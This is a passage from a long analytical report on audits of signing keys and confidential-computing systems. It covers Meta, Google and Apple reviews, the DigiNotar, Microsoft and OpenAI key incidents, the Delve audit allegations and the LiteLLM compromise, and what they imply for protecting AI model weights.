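Three less severe findings bear directly on signed weights. Meta publishes hashes of its model weights and prompts, and shows the files themselves only to contracted reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. At the time of the review, it hashed each file, put the hashes in order of filename and hashed the result:

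$$D = H(H(f_1), H(f_2), \dots, H(f_n))$$

The calculation of $D$ did not include the file names. A malicious engineer could therefore include an apparently unused file in the version shown to reviewers, then rename the files so that the server loaded that file as the model. $D$ would not change as long as the files stayed in the same order. An OMS manifest would reveal the renaming because it lists each file's path next to its hash.

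Hess and colleagues rated the problem low severity, and Meta had not fixed it when they finished. Meta replied that these files cannot run code on the server and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. Its reply addresses the most dangerous version of the attack, but swapping two prompts could still change what the model does.

The reviewers also altered a file so that it no longer matched its published hash. The server's check detected the mismatch and printed an error, but the main program started anyway. A basic requirement in Meta (2025) is that the system must "fail closed or become publicly discoverable" if someone tries to modify its guarantees. An auditor who confirmed only that the check existed would have missed the problem. Meta fixed it, and a new test confirmed that the main program now refuses to start.

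The third finding concerned pickle, a file format that can carry hidden code along with the weights. A correct hash or signature on such a file would not make it safe to open. Meta has moved to software that does not load models in this format.

By the end of the fix review, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 findings, partially resolved 4 and left 8 unresolved, none of them of high or medium severity. CyberInsider (2026) wrongly reported that Meta had addressed all the issues before release. Readers can check that claim against the published report, which is a good reason to publish such reports.

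### What NCC Group added at Meta

NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and left one unfixed. The remaining five were all low-risk or informational. The findings on keys included a server key stored unencrypted inside the protected environment and certificates that were valid for too long.

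NCC Group and Trail of Bits both found that phones would accept old, vulnerable server software indefinitely. NCC Group put this among its three most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated it informational. Both also found that Meta could identify a particular user's requests by giving that user a special encryption key, which would defeat the system's anonymity. Meta now distributes these keys through Fastly, a company that relays the requests and hides users' internet addresses. Only NCC Group reported that a compromised host could attach extra network connections to the protected environment and send data out through them. Two competent teams with similar access produced different lists of findings, so a third team would probably have found something else.

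Bakos Lang and colleagues also published an inventory of the system's keys and who holds them. It includes a signing key at Fastly for the encryption keys Fastly distributes, whereas Hess and colleagues write that Meta controls the key that signs them. Both may be right if there are two signatures or if the arrangement changed during the reviews. An outsider can't tell whether either explanation is correct, but can ask Meta who signs the encryption keys.

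Neither firm reviewed how Cloudflare, Fastly, AMD or NVIDIA protect their own keys. How Cloudflare protects its signing key matters a great deal because phones reject software that Cloudflare has not signed for. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must also trust Meta to control access to its signing keys and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

### Google's private reports and public overview

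NCC Group spent 21 of its 100 person-days at Google on the architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on the public overview. It examined the encrypted connection between phone and server, the part that hides users' internet addresses, and the code that checks software against Google's log. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform for trusted execution environments.

The most notable findings were modest. Someone might be able to identify users from the timing of their requests, and an attacker could overload some components. The encrypted connection also did not tie together all of its setup messages, which might allow various attacks on the protocol. NCC Group rated this last problem low risk but could not determine how easy it would be to exploit. Google said it was working on the findings and argued that the large number of users makes the timing attack difficult.

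The reviewers conclude that the overall system protects users well against a rogue administrator, but explain that Google "as a whole organization" could still read the data, for instance by having Borg Prime authorise a modified server. They knew of no commercially reasonable defence that Google had left out. Any practical system has to decrypt the data to run the model, and Google designs the chips that do this.

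Google writes in its technical brief that an external auditor validated that the design "meets strict privacy and security guidelines". This fairly summarises the favourable part of the audit but omits the excluded platform and the trust users must still place in Google.

### Apple's ceremony and its outside observer

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's announcement of the system, says the company photographs each server's components at high resolution in the factory, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre. Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises* quotes Apple's statement that "a third-party observer not affiliated with Apple" monitors this process.

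Apple does not name the observer in that passage or say what the observer can see, whether they can stop a certificate, or who they report to. Even an observer who can only watch is useful, because staff would have to deceive or recruit one more person to certify a tampered server. But outsiders can't assess the observer's work without a name or a report.

Ernst & Young's examination gives firmer evidence. A SOC 3 report uses the same criteria as SOC 2, but it is shorter, is meant for general distribution and omits the auditor's individual tests. The firm concluded that Apple's controls for preparing servers were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) covers the year to July 2025, so there is no gap between the two periods.

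According to Apple, people from three of its teams must take part in the ceremony, and the keys that sign server certificates stay in offline HSMs. A single ceremony can cover thousands of servers, so a program carries out most of the checks, including comparing each server's software with the transparency log. Staff first confirm that they are using an approved version of the program. Apple says it also checks that the HSMs have issued no certificates outside a ceremony.

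The written description mentions no participants from outside Apple. The auditor may have attended ceremonies, since Apple says verifying the program requires observing it and repeating its checks. The public version doesn't specify how many ceremonies the auditor attended or whether any test failed.

Ernst & Young also gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services. It excluded physical security at three data-centre companies that house some of the servers, for which Apple relies on those companies' own audit reports. The audit report states on its first page that ordinary readers may not rely on it.

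Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* mentions that outside auditors and selected researchers had early access to the system. They do not appear to have published a technical report comparable to those on Meta. But Apple made it easier for others to examine the system in October 2024 by releasing a security guide and a virtual research environment to the public, as AppleInsider reported.

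### Compared with a SOC 2 audit report

| | Trail of Bits at Meta | A typical SOC 2 Type 2 examination |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Reads code and attacks the running system | Tests the controls in management's description, often by sampling records |
| Duration | Four weeks, plus a later check of fixes | Covers several months to a year |
| Independence | The client pays, and no outside body accredits the reviewer | The client pays, but professional rules and peer review apply |
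| What readers can check | Anyone can follow the reasoning behind each finding | Customers under a confidentiality agreement can read each test and its result |

A SOC 2 auditor would probably not discover that a hash omits filenames, or that a server starts after a failed check. Hess and colleagues had to break a file on purpose to find the second problem. But they could not have established in four weeks that Apple's HSMs issued no stray certificates for a year. A developer with valuable signing keys would want both kinds of examination.

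A published technical review may still not be independent of the client. Meta commissioned the Trail of Bits report and asked for it to be public. In an earlier review of encrypted disks in Google's cloud, NCC Group (2024) left out some details at Google's request. Readers also can't repeat most of the tests at Meta because much of the code is private. But they can judge whether a scenario is plausible and whether Meta's reply addresses it, which they can't do with a certificate.

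### After the reviewers leave

Hess and colleagues examined Meta's system in February 2025, while Meta was still developing it, and concentrated on chat summaries. By the time heise online's *Writing Help* discussed the two reviews, WhatsApp was also using the system to help people write messages. Meta could replace all the software the reviewers examined, and their reports would still be accurate about the old version.

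A public log of software versions limits this problem. Phones won't connect to a server whose measurement is missing from the log, so Meta can't introduce a new version without logging it, even for one user. Researchers can obtain each new version and check it for changes. The log doesn't prevent Meta from publishing malicious software, and Hess and colleagues accept this. They judge the system by "eventual transparency", meaning that somebody is likely to find malicious code at some point.

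That only works if researchers can get the software and understand it. Hess and colleagues want Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging a version and releasing it, and to provide tools for running it on ordinary cloud machines. Until outsiders can reproduce the software from source, they have to search for backdoors in compiled programs, which is slow and easy to get wrong.

Meta also needs to retire old versions of its server software. After the review, it made the software's log proofs expire after three weeks, though Hess and colleagues had suggested 24 hours. A version known to be vulnerable could therefore remain acceptable for up to three weeks unless Meta revoked it sooner.

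Then there is Cloudflare, which signs the state of the log at regular intervals. If it colluded with Meta, it could show one version of the log to one researcher and another version to someone else. To detect this, the two would have to compare every entry. Hess and colleagues recommend including the previous fingerprint in each new one,

$$D_{x+1} = H(D_x, T_{x+1})$$

where $T_{x+1}$ is the new entry. Two researchers whose latest fingerprints matched would then know that they had seen the same history. Meta had not adopted this by the end of the review, but said that future versions would rely less on trust in a third party.

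Google publishes fingerprints of the server software in a public ledger before the software handles requests. But in the system NCC Group reviewed, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestations to confirm that servers ran only software listed in that ledger. Google has promised to make this inspection possible.

### Using the same methods to protect weights

In all three systems, the user's data is the secret and the server's operator is a possible attacker. A developer that rents machines from a cloud provider is in the user's position, because it must send its weights to hardware that someone else controls. If it releases the data key only after a remote attestation, most of the checks Meta had to add apply unchanged: the attestation must be recent, the processor must be fully patched and on a list of known machines, and the measurement must cover every setting the host can change.

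The developer should also avoid relying on the host to verify its own systems. NCC Group (2025) tested a service in Google's cloud whose attestations either Google or Intel can verify. Using Intel's verifier would prevent someone who controlled only Google's verifier from approving the wrong software, but it would not help against someone who can extract a key from the processor.

For that situation, Hess and colleagues recommend locked enclosures, numbered seals and a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the machine, which would erase its keys from memory. Physical security was outside their main scope, however. A developer could require these measures of a cloud provider and send an inspector to check.

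Some of the strongest protections for users do very little for weights. Suppose an attacker controls one server out of 1,000 and the system assigns requests at random. A user who sends 20 requests has a chance of only

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 2\%$$

of reaching that server at least once. But if each server holds a complete copy of the model, the attacker has all the weights as soon as he can read that server's memory. Hiding users' addresses makes no difference to him, nor does deleting each request after answering it. Weights stay in memory for as long as the service runs.

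Eventual transparency also works less well for weights. If a researcher finds a backdoor in WhatsApp's servers after a month, Meta can remove it and protect future messages. But a developer that learns after a month that its approved software was leaking weights can't get them back, so it needs to review each version before releasing a key to it. Letting outsiders inspect model files the way Meta does would also add risk, because each reviewer's copy of the secret weights could be stolen. Reviewers could instead examine the files on the developer's premises.

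Protecting weights also requires trusting hardware makers, because Anderson and colleagues' argument about chips applies to anything a chip must decrypt to use. Google designs its own AI chips and runs the data centres that contain them. The review covered a different service from the one Anthropic rents, but it supports Habryka's general point that attestation and key release can stop a rogue administrator more reliably than they can stop the company that owns the machines.

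## Audited organisations that lost control of keys

Private inference is too new to show how a system fares in the years after a good review. Certificate authorities such as DigiCert, which issue the certificates browsers use to recognise websites, have a much longer record. Browser makers trust only certificate authorities that undergo regular outside audits, which directly cover their signing keys.

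The lost keys described below signed website certificates, login tokens and applications, not model weights. But developers protect weight-signing keys with the same devices and procedures, and there is no comparable public record of lost weight-signing keys.

### A key ceremony, step by step

A certificate authority normally creates its root key, the one at the top of its chain of certificates, in a witnessed key ceremony. Details vary, but a typical ceremony goes like this:

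1. Staff write a script listing every command and the person who will carry it out, and the auditor reads it in advance.
2. The operator, the keyholders and the witnesses enter a secure room and sign a register, and someone starts a camera.
3. They take an HSM and a computer with no network connection out of sealed bags and compare the seal numbers with the script.
4. The operator checks the hash of the software and sets up the HSM. Each keyholder receives a smartcard and chooses a PIN.
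5. The HSM creates the key pair internally and signs the root certificate. The witnesses write down the certificate's fingerprint.
6. The operator makes an encrypted copy of the key for a backup HSM at another site.
7. Staff seal the equipment and cards in new numbered bags and lock them in separate safes. Everyone signs the script, including notes of anything that went differently.

The industry's common rules call for an auditor to witness the creation of a root key or for the company to film the whole process.

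Many HSMs split the secret $s$ that activates a key among the cards. If any three of five cards should be enough, the HSM picks random numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ and calculates

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 \pmod p$$

where $p$ is a large prime number. Card 1 stores $f(1)$, card 2 stores $f(2)$, and so on. Three points determine the curve, which gives $f(0) = s$. With only two points, a curve exists for every possible value of $s$, so two dishonest keyholders learn nothing.

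The cards control only activation. Once three keyholders have activated a key, the HSM may sign whatever an authorised computer sends until someone deactivates the key. A root key can stay in a safe for most of the year, but a company that sells certificates all day needs some signing keys active all day.

### What the auditors certified at DigiNotar

Certificate authorities mostly choose between two kinds of audit. Under WebTrust, which North American accountants developed, an accountant gives an opinion on management's statement about its controls, much as in SOC 2. Under the standards of the European body ETSI, a certifier assesses the company and issues a certificate. The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar obtained both kinds of audit from the accounting group PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

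The WebTrust opinion covered May 2007 to November 2008 and applied to DigiNotar's Extended Validation certificates, which require a more thorough check of the applicant's identity. In *Independent Auditors' Report*, De Bruijn (2008) agreed with management that DigiNotar had effective controls to protect the integrity of its keys throughout their life cycles. He tested a selection of transactions and whether the controls worked in practice. His one exception was that DigiNotar had left the "Business Category" field out of its certificates. He also warned that controls can miss errors and fraud, and that his conclusions might not hold in later periods.

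PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) issued DigiNotar's ETSI certificate on 1 November 2010 for three years, subject to yearly surveillance audits. It confirmed that DigiNotar's "management system for issuance of certificates" met two ETSI standards, and its scope included generating and revoking certificates. The certificate doesn't list the keys or tests involved. KPMG's *Audit Conclusion* (2011) for an Estonian certificate authority gives a similar objective, to assess whether policy requirements for operation and management accord with the ETSI standards, which an auditor can do without trying to break into the authority's systems.

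When an intruder broke into DigiNotar's systems in June 2011, the company had a valid certificate less than eight months old, from a certifier supervised by the Dutch Accreditation Council. Another security firm also regularly carried out penetration tests for the company.

### How the intruder reached the HSM

The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated the DigiNotar breach. Its report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), describes a network with 24 internal segments. The servers that managed certificates were in a physically secure room with the HSM, on a segment with no direct access from the internet. But the firewall had many exceptions for traffic between segments. The intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, moved through its office network, reached the secure segment on 1 July, and first succeeded in creating a rogue certificate on 10 July.

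DigiNotar's eight certificate servers all belonged to the same Windows domain, so one username and password gave access to all of them. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reported that the password was weak enough for an attacker to find by trying many combinations. The web servers ran outdated software. None of the servers Fox-IT examined had antivirus protection, which would normally have detected some of the intruder's tools.

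An intruder who controlled a certificate server could send the HSM requests that looked routine whenever the relevant key was active, so he did not need to extract any keys. Staff activated keys with smartcards, but DigiNotar could not produce records of when they had done so. Some servers had been automatically producing signed lists of revoked certificates, which suggested that their keys were also active and available to the intruder.

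According to DigiNotar, the smartcard for one certificate authority, which was used for electronic payments in shops, stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. If that authority's key really was inactive, the intruder could not have signed anything with it, even though he controlled the server. Where keys were active, the secure room and the HSM did little to protect them from someone using DigiNotar's own software.

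Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates, including 26 for *.google.com, which would cover any Google subdomain, and 25 for the CIA's website. The true number could be higher, because DigiNotar kept its certificate servers' logs on the same servers, where the intruder had full administrative rights and had tampered with some of the records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues explain that investigators could therefore treat a suspicious entry as a clue but could not infer anything from the absence of one. DigiNotar could no longer vouch for any certificate from the affected authorities, including those that Dutch government services relied on.

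### How the breach came to light

DigiNotar found many of the certificates before the public knew about the breach:

| Date in 2011 | Discovery |
|---|---|
| 19 July | A routine check at DigiNotar reveals 128 rogue certificates |
| 20 July | DigiNotar finds 129 more |
| By 27 July | DigiNotar finds another 75 |
| 29 July | DigiNotar finds one for *.google.com |
| 28 August | A Gmail user posts his browser's warning about another *.google.com certificate |
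| 5 September | Fox-IT publishes a list of 531 |

On 19 July, DigiNotar restored an automated check that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its back-office records. The check had stopped working, and by the time it was restored the first rogue certificates were nine days old. By the end of July, DigiNotar had revoked 333 certificates, or 63% of the rogue certificates that Fox-IT later identified.

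DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident. Its penetration-testing firm concluded on 27 July that the intruder had taken over two certificate servers, but Fox-IT later found that all eight were compromised. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to customers or the authorities.

In August, somebody used the remaining Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. Many browsers check with a certificate authority whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number that wasn't on its list of revoked certificates, even if DigiNotar had no record of issuing it. On 1 September, at Fox-IT's suggestion, DigiNotar changed the server to return "good" only for certificates it had a record of issuing.

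The Gmail user received a warning because Google's Chrome browser ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. The intruder could alter DigiNotar's records but not the user's browser. Germany's government response team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. Browser makers and the Dutch government stopped trusting DigiNotar, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

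### The argument over PwC

In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, Schultze (2011) asked on browser maker Mozilla's mailing list whether PwC would have to explain its opinion and whether Mozilla would keep accepting PwC's audits. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson replied that this was still to be decided.

Jean-Marc Desperrier, another participant, offered three explanations. A company with major faults might be able to pass a properly conducted audit, in which case the criteria needed to change. DigiNotar might have hidden something from PwC, or PwC might have done poor work.

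Published evidence doesn't show which of these is right. An auditor who tried to reach the certificate servers from the office network, or tested the strength of the administrator password, would have had a good chance of finding serious problems. But Fox-IT examined the network in 2011, and some of the faults could have appeared after PwC issued the certificate. A certifier who mainly compared policies and procedures with ETSI's requirements might also have missed them. DigiNotar's published ETSI certificate is too short to show which tests PwC performed.

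Some problems may have been older. The security company F-Secure reported signs that someone had broken into DigiNotar's website in May 2009, between the WebTrust opinion and the ETSI certificate. Prins had not yet investigated this when he wrote his interim report.

Schultze suggested that Mozilla should have required more of the audit documents instead of a one-page statement. A participant called Ian G, who had worked as an auditor, thought this would achieve little because auditors could always defend their work by arguing that their tests met a reasonable standard, that the threat had changed since the audit, or that the criteria were too vague. Yet he also recalled a failure at the certificate authority Comodo about two years earlier. Someone later found the problem described in the audit report, but nobody had noticed it in time. This supports publishing audit reports, but only if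 people read them.

Lucas Adamski proposed suspending an auditor for six months after the first compromise of a client that had passed its audit, for twelve months after the second, and for life after the third. Auditors would then have a reason to care about more than repeat business. The proposal would also punish large firms for their size, however. Suppose that even an excellently audited company has a 1% chance of a compromise each year, and that these are independent. An auditor with 5 clients would have about a 5% chance of a suspension in a given year, while one with 50 clients would have a chance of

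$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

It would be fairer to suspend an auditor only after an investigation finds that the weakness was within the audit's scope, existed at the time, and would have been visible to a competent tester.

### The Microsoft key from 2016

Cloud companies also sign the tokens that keep users logged in. Each token identifies a user, and a mail server that receives one checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Someone with the signing key can therefore create a token for any user the key covers, without knowing any passwords.

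In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

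Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but the key could still sign valid tokens in 2023. Microsoft rarely replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts and did so by hand. It stopped altogether in 2021, after a major outage linked to a manual replacement. It had automated the process for business accounts but not yet for consumer accounts, and had no alerts for ageing keys.

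The key was only for consumer accounts, so it should not have opened business or government mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun to list consumer and business keys in one place and had not adequately updated its token-checking software to tell them apart. The mail system confirmed that a listed key had signed the token but did not check that it was the right kind of key. A user of a signed model can make the same mistake by verifying the signature but not who made it.

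An auditor who sampled Microsoft's key replacements could have missed that the company had stopped replacing keys, since there would have been no new replacements to sample. To find this, she would have to start with a list of every key the systems still accept and compare each key's age with the company's rule.

On 15 and 16 June, State Department analysts discovered the intrusion through an alert they had written, "Big Yellow Taxi", which detected unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that the intruders were forging tokens.

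### What Microsoft never established

When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses but still did not know how or when the group had stolen the key. In September 2023 it had said publicly that the key had probably been in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. According to this account, the dump had moved from the secure signing system to a less protected network, where the group had access through an engineer's account in 2021.

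Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until 12 March 2024. It told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought the cause was known could not properly judge the risk of staying with Microsoft. Whether the group stole other keys was also unresolved.

The date of the theft affects how much regular replacement would have helped. If the group took the key in 2021, monthly replacement would have made it useless long before 2023, but a group that could still steal keys in 2023 might have taken a newer one. The Board therefore also recommends keeping keys in isolated systems such as HSMs, logging all access to them, and preserving those logs for at least two years after a key expires.

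It also describes a defence that Google uses where possible. Google records each login credential in a database when it issues one and checks the database when somebody presents it. A thief with the signing key would then have to alter the database as well. DigiNotar's routine check made a similar comparison, but only after a certificate was in circulation.

The Board does not identify an audit report that covered Microsoft's consumer signing system, so the theft can't be counted as a case where an auditor had approved the system. But the Board concluded that the US government's compliance rules did not consistently require sound key management. For example, FedRAMP's control SC-12 lets each provider set its own rules for replacing keys. The Board wanted NIST to update its catalogue of controls and FedRAMP to be able to order special expert reviews of cloud services after serious incidents.

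### OpenAI's app-signing certificates

OpenAI replaced its Mac signing certificate twice in 2026 after malicious software packages reached its systems. In the March incident, intruders had hijacked a developer's account and published two infected versions of the Axios library, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026). (The news site has no connection with the library.)

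OpenAI blamed a misconfigured build process. The process identified an outside component by a label that could later point to different code, instead of by the hash of an exact version. It also accepted new packages without waiting to see whether anyone reported a problem. An auditor could find both settings in a single configuration file if the build system was in scope.

OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably did not obtain the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran relative to when the build process loaded the certificate. This inference is reasonable, but a complete record of the data that left the machine would be stronger evidence.

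In May, malware reached some of OpenAI's source code repositories and exposed more keys. OpenAI announced on 13 May that the incident affected its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. The attacker had taken a limited amount of credential material from the repositories, but OpenAI didn't specify whether this included the signing keys. The company replaced the certificates for all its applications and planned to revoke the old Mac certificate on 12 June. That certificate was presumably the replacement OpenAI had introduced in April, so it had lasted about a month.

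A certificate contains only public information, so OpenAI would have had little reason to replace so many unless the matching private keys might also have been exposed. If copies of those keys were in a code repository, an HSM could not protect them. An auditor can search the repositories for private keys in much less time than it takes to inspect an HSM.

OpenAI said in both statements that it had found no misuse of the certificates. Its evidence is strongest for Mac applications, which also need Apple's approval (notarisation). OpenAI reviewed all the approvals obtained with its old certificates and found none that were unexpected. Windows doesn't require this kind of approval, so a thief could sign a fake ChatGPT application for Windows without creating a central record. OpenAI might learn of it only when somebody came across the program.

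Companies that restrict which applications their staff can run also had to consider whether to update their rules for the new certificate. OpenAI told them that rules based on its Apple team number might not need updating, because the number had stayed the same. But a fake application signed with a stolen older key would carry the same number. A rule based on the new certificate's fingerprint would reject it.

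OpenAI's public statements don't show whether its SOC 2 auditor had tested the build system or the repositories. As with Microsoft, it is therefore unclear whether the keys were lost despite an audit or were outside the audit's scope.

### What a failure after a clean audit proves

DigiNotar is the clearest of these cases because PwC had certified the service the intruder abused. The breach shows that a valid ETSI certificate was not enough to keep DigiNotar's keys safe. It is much weaker evidence that such audits are useless, because nobody can see the breaches they prevented.

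Suppose that without audits, six of the certificate authorities that browsers trust would lose control of a signing key within ten years. The public will see two losses if audits prevent the other four, and all six if audits prevent none. Either way, every company that failed will have passed an audit, because browsers don't trust companies that haven't. The clean audits of failed companies therefore don't show whether audits prevent losses.

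Estimating the benefit of an audit requires knowing how many similar companies lose control of their keys without one. Studying a rule change that forced some companies to undergo stricter audits earlier than others would be more informative than comparing audited AI developers with unaudited ones, because the audited ones are probably larger and attract more capable attackers.

It is also unsurprising that auditors did not discover these intrusions as they happened. The intruder was active in DigiNotar's network for about five weeks. An auditor who visits for one week at a random time of year has only about a $6/52$, or 12%, chance of overlapping with a five-week intrusion, and even then she might not examine the affected systems.

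Auditors can more realistically check whether a company would notice an intrusion than find an intruder themselves. At DigiNotar, an auditor could have used the same test as for Sigstore's logs, by having an administrator issue a harmless certificate with no matching back-office record. If she had done this while the routine check was broken, she would have found the fault.

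## The Delve allegations and the trustworthiness of audit reports

Critics of Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, say that it wrote the results of security audits itself and found auditors willing to sign them. This is a more serious accusation than the one in the DigiNotar case, where critics suspected the auditor of poor work.

Delve prepares companies for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 by supplying policies, collecting evidence and passing it to an auditor. In December 2025, several hundred of its customers received an email saying that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports was open to the public. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, an anonymous writer published an analysis of those reports on 18 March 2026. In *Delve*, the writer, DeepDelver (2026), claims to work for one of the affected customers and to have compared notes with people at others.

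### The leaked reports

DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 259 of them Type 2. The same sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" appears in 493 of the 494. Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the test results, although the customer had not yet filled in a description of its own company. The leak also included a spreadsheet row with "sdf" typed into several fields, and a draft audit report with the same values. Another draft had one accounting firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

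Apart from the provider's name, the network descriptions were also the same whether the customer rented machines from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A reader could not have learned from them which KMS held a company's encryption keys.

Shared wording doesn't prove fraud, since auditors also reuse text, but the shared results are harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 reports state that the auditor could not test certain controls because the events that would trigger them had not occurred. No customer supposedly had a security incident, made a significant change to anyone's role, or lost a client of its own during its audit period, which was typically three months.

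Suppose a company has a 95% chance of getting through three months without a significant change of role, and that companies are independent. The chance that all 259 do so is

$$0.95^{259} \approx 0.0000017$$

or about 1 in 590,000. Security incidents are rarer. If each company has a 99% chance of avoiding one, all 259 will avoid them about 7% of the time, so that result alone would not be very suspicious. But the sentence reporting it has the same missing word in every report.

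DeepDelver also says that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, ten default risks, and three "security incidents" to accept as a simulation. Delve marked training and device checks as complete for employees who had done neither. A few of the company's laptops didn't support disk encryption, but Delve still approved the company under HIPAA, the US law on health data. These claims rest on the word of anonymous customers, and DeepDelver admits that the company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate.

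### Delve's denials

Delve confirmed the leak but disputes almost everything else. The table draws on an email from Delve's chief executive to customers, which DeepDelver reproduces, and on the company's public replies, as described by TechInformed and IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

| Claim | Published evidence | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the link could open customers' draft audit reports | The spreadsheet and the reports | True of the spreadsheet, through human error; nobody reached its platform or databases |
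| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Drafts with results but no customer description | Independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports and opinions |
| Delve supplied fabricated evidence | Screenshots and customers' accounts | The materials were standard templates |
| Auditors signed without checking | Final reports that match the drafts apart from the signature | It doesn't issue "fake" reports, and customers can bring their own auditor |

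Even if auditors issue the final reports, as Delve states, the reports could still be worthless. An accountant who signs a conclusion that someone else wrote before the audit has legally issued it. DeepDelver's comparison of drafts with final reports is therefore important, but DeepDelver shows only a few examples. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence because they should contain the samples and screenshots behind each result, but nobody appears to have published any.

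On 24 March, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. The offer could help a customer with a doubtful report, but it isn't an admission that the first audit was false. Sherry reported that technology companies were distancing themselves from Delve. Delve also left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, according to *The Delve Scandal* (2026). That blog post is by Captain Compliance, another compliance company, and states many of the allegations as fact.

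No court, regulator or accounting body appears to have published a finding on whether Delve fabricated evidence or reports. The AICPA, which sets the standards for SOC 2, issued a notice about the allegations. According to Pearlman's summary of the notice in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, the institute will act against members if it finds that they were unlicensed, had not enrolled in peer review or had not followed professional standards.

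Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) links Delve to a data breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies. A class action filed on 1 April accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic security. The claim is unproven, and a ruling on it would not necessarily address Delve's audits.

### LiteLLM's certifications and the stolen publishing token

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to more than 100 providers of AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Breached.Company (2026) reports that it is downloaded 97 million times a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it.

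The company behind LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on its website and had used Delve for both, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026). TechInformed found a claim of SOC 2 Type 2 on LiteLLM's enterprise page, while Breached.Company describes a Type 1 badge on the homepage, which would be weaker evidence. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new audits for both standards, without mentioning Delve. Nobody appears to have shown that LiteLLM's own reports were false.

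LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that its automated build process ran, according to a statement quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026). Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign back to a compromise of Trivy on 19 March. According to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026), the attackers then used a stolen token to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. Like a poorly protected signing key, the token let whoever held it publish software as LiteLLM.

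The malicious code collected credentials from machines, including cloud logins, keys for remote access to servers and the secrets of automated build systems. An attacker who stole an AI developer's cloud login could decrypt the model weights if the KMS policy allowed that login to use the key. Breached.Company's totals of 500,000 machines and 300 GB of data have no clear source.

The length of the exposure is uncertain. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says the first package was uploaded at 10:39 UTC and the packages were available for about 40 minutes, which would be until about 11:19. But in Integrity360's timeline, researchers discovered the attack at 11:48, when a bug in the malware crashed one of their machines. The version a company installed is therefore a more reliable sign of whether it was affected than the time of installation. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image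 were safe because that image specified exact versions of its components. According to its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM later published SHA-256 hashes of the releases it had checked.

No source shows that a false audit report caused the LiteLLM compromise, and the compromise is poor evidence that LiteLLM's audits were fake. A careful auditor might have asked why a scanner ran with access to a publishing token, but many would not have. OpenAI's build process ran a malicious package a week later, and nobody has accused OpenAI's auditors of inventing their results.

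### Safeguards against a false report

A licensed accounting firm must sign a SOC 2 report. State boards of accountancy issue and can withdraw these licences. Anyone can look up many of them in CPAverify, a database that the US financial regulator also uses, according to NASBA's *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies*. The AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that signing without a licence breaks state law. A licence check would reveal an unlicensed signer, but not a licensed accountant who signs reports without checking them.

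The peer review, held every three years, is meant to catch that accountant. It ends in a rating of pass, pass with deficiency or fail. A new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols. Pearlman points out that the firm can advertise itself as enrolled in the meantime, although nobody has reviewed its work. At ten reports a week, it could issue about 780 before its first review.

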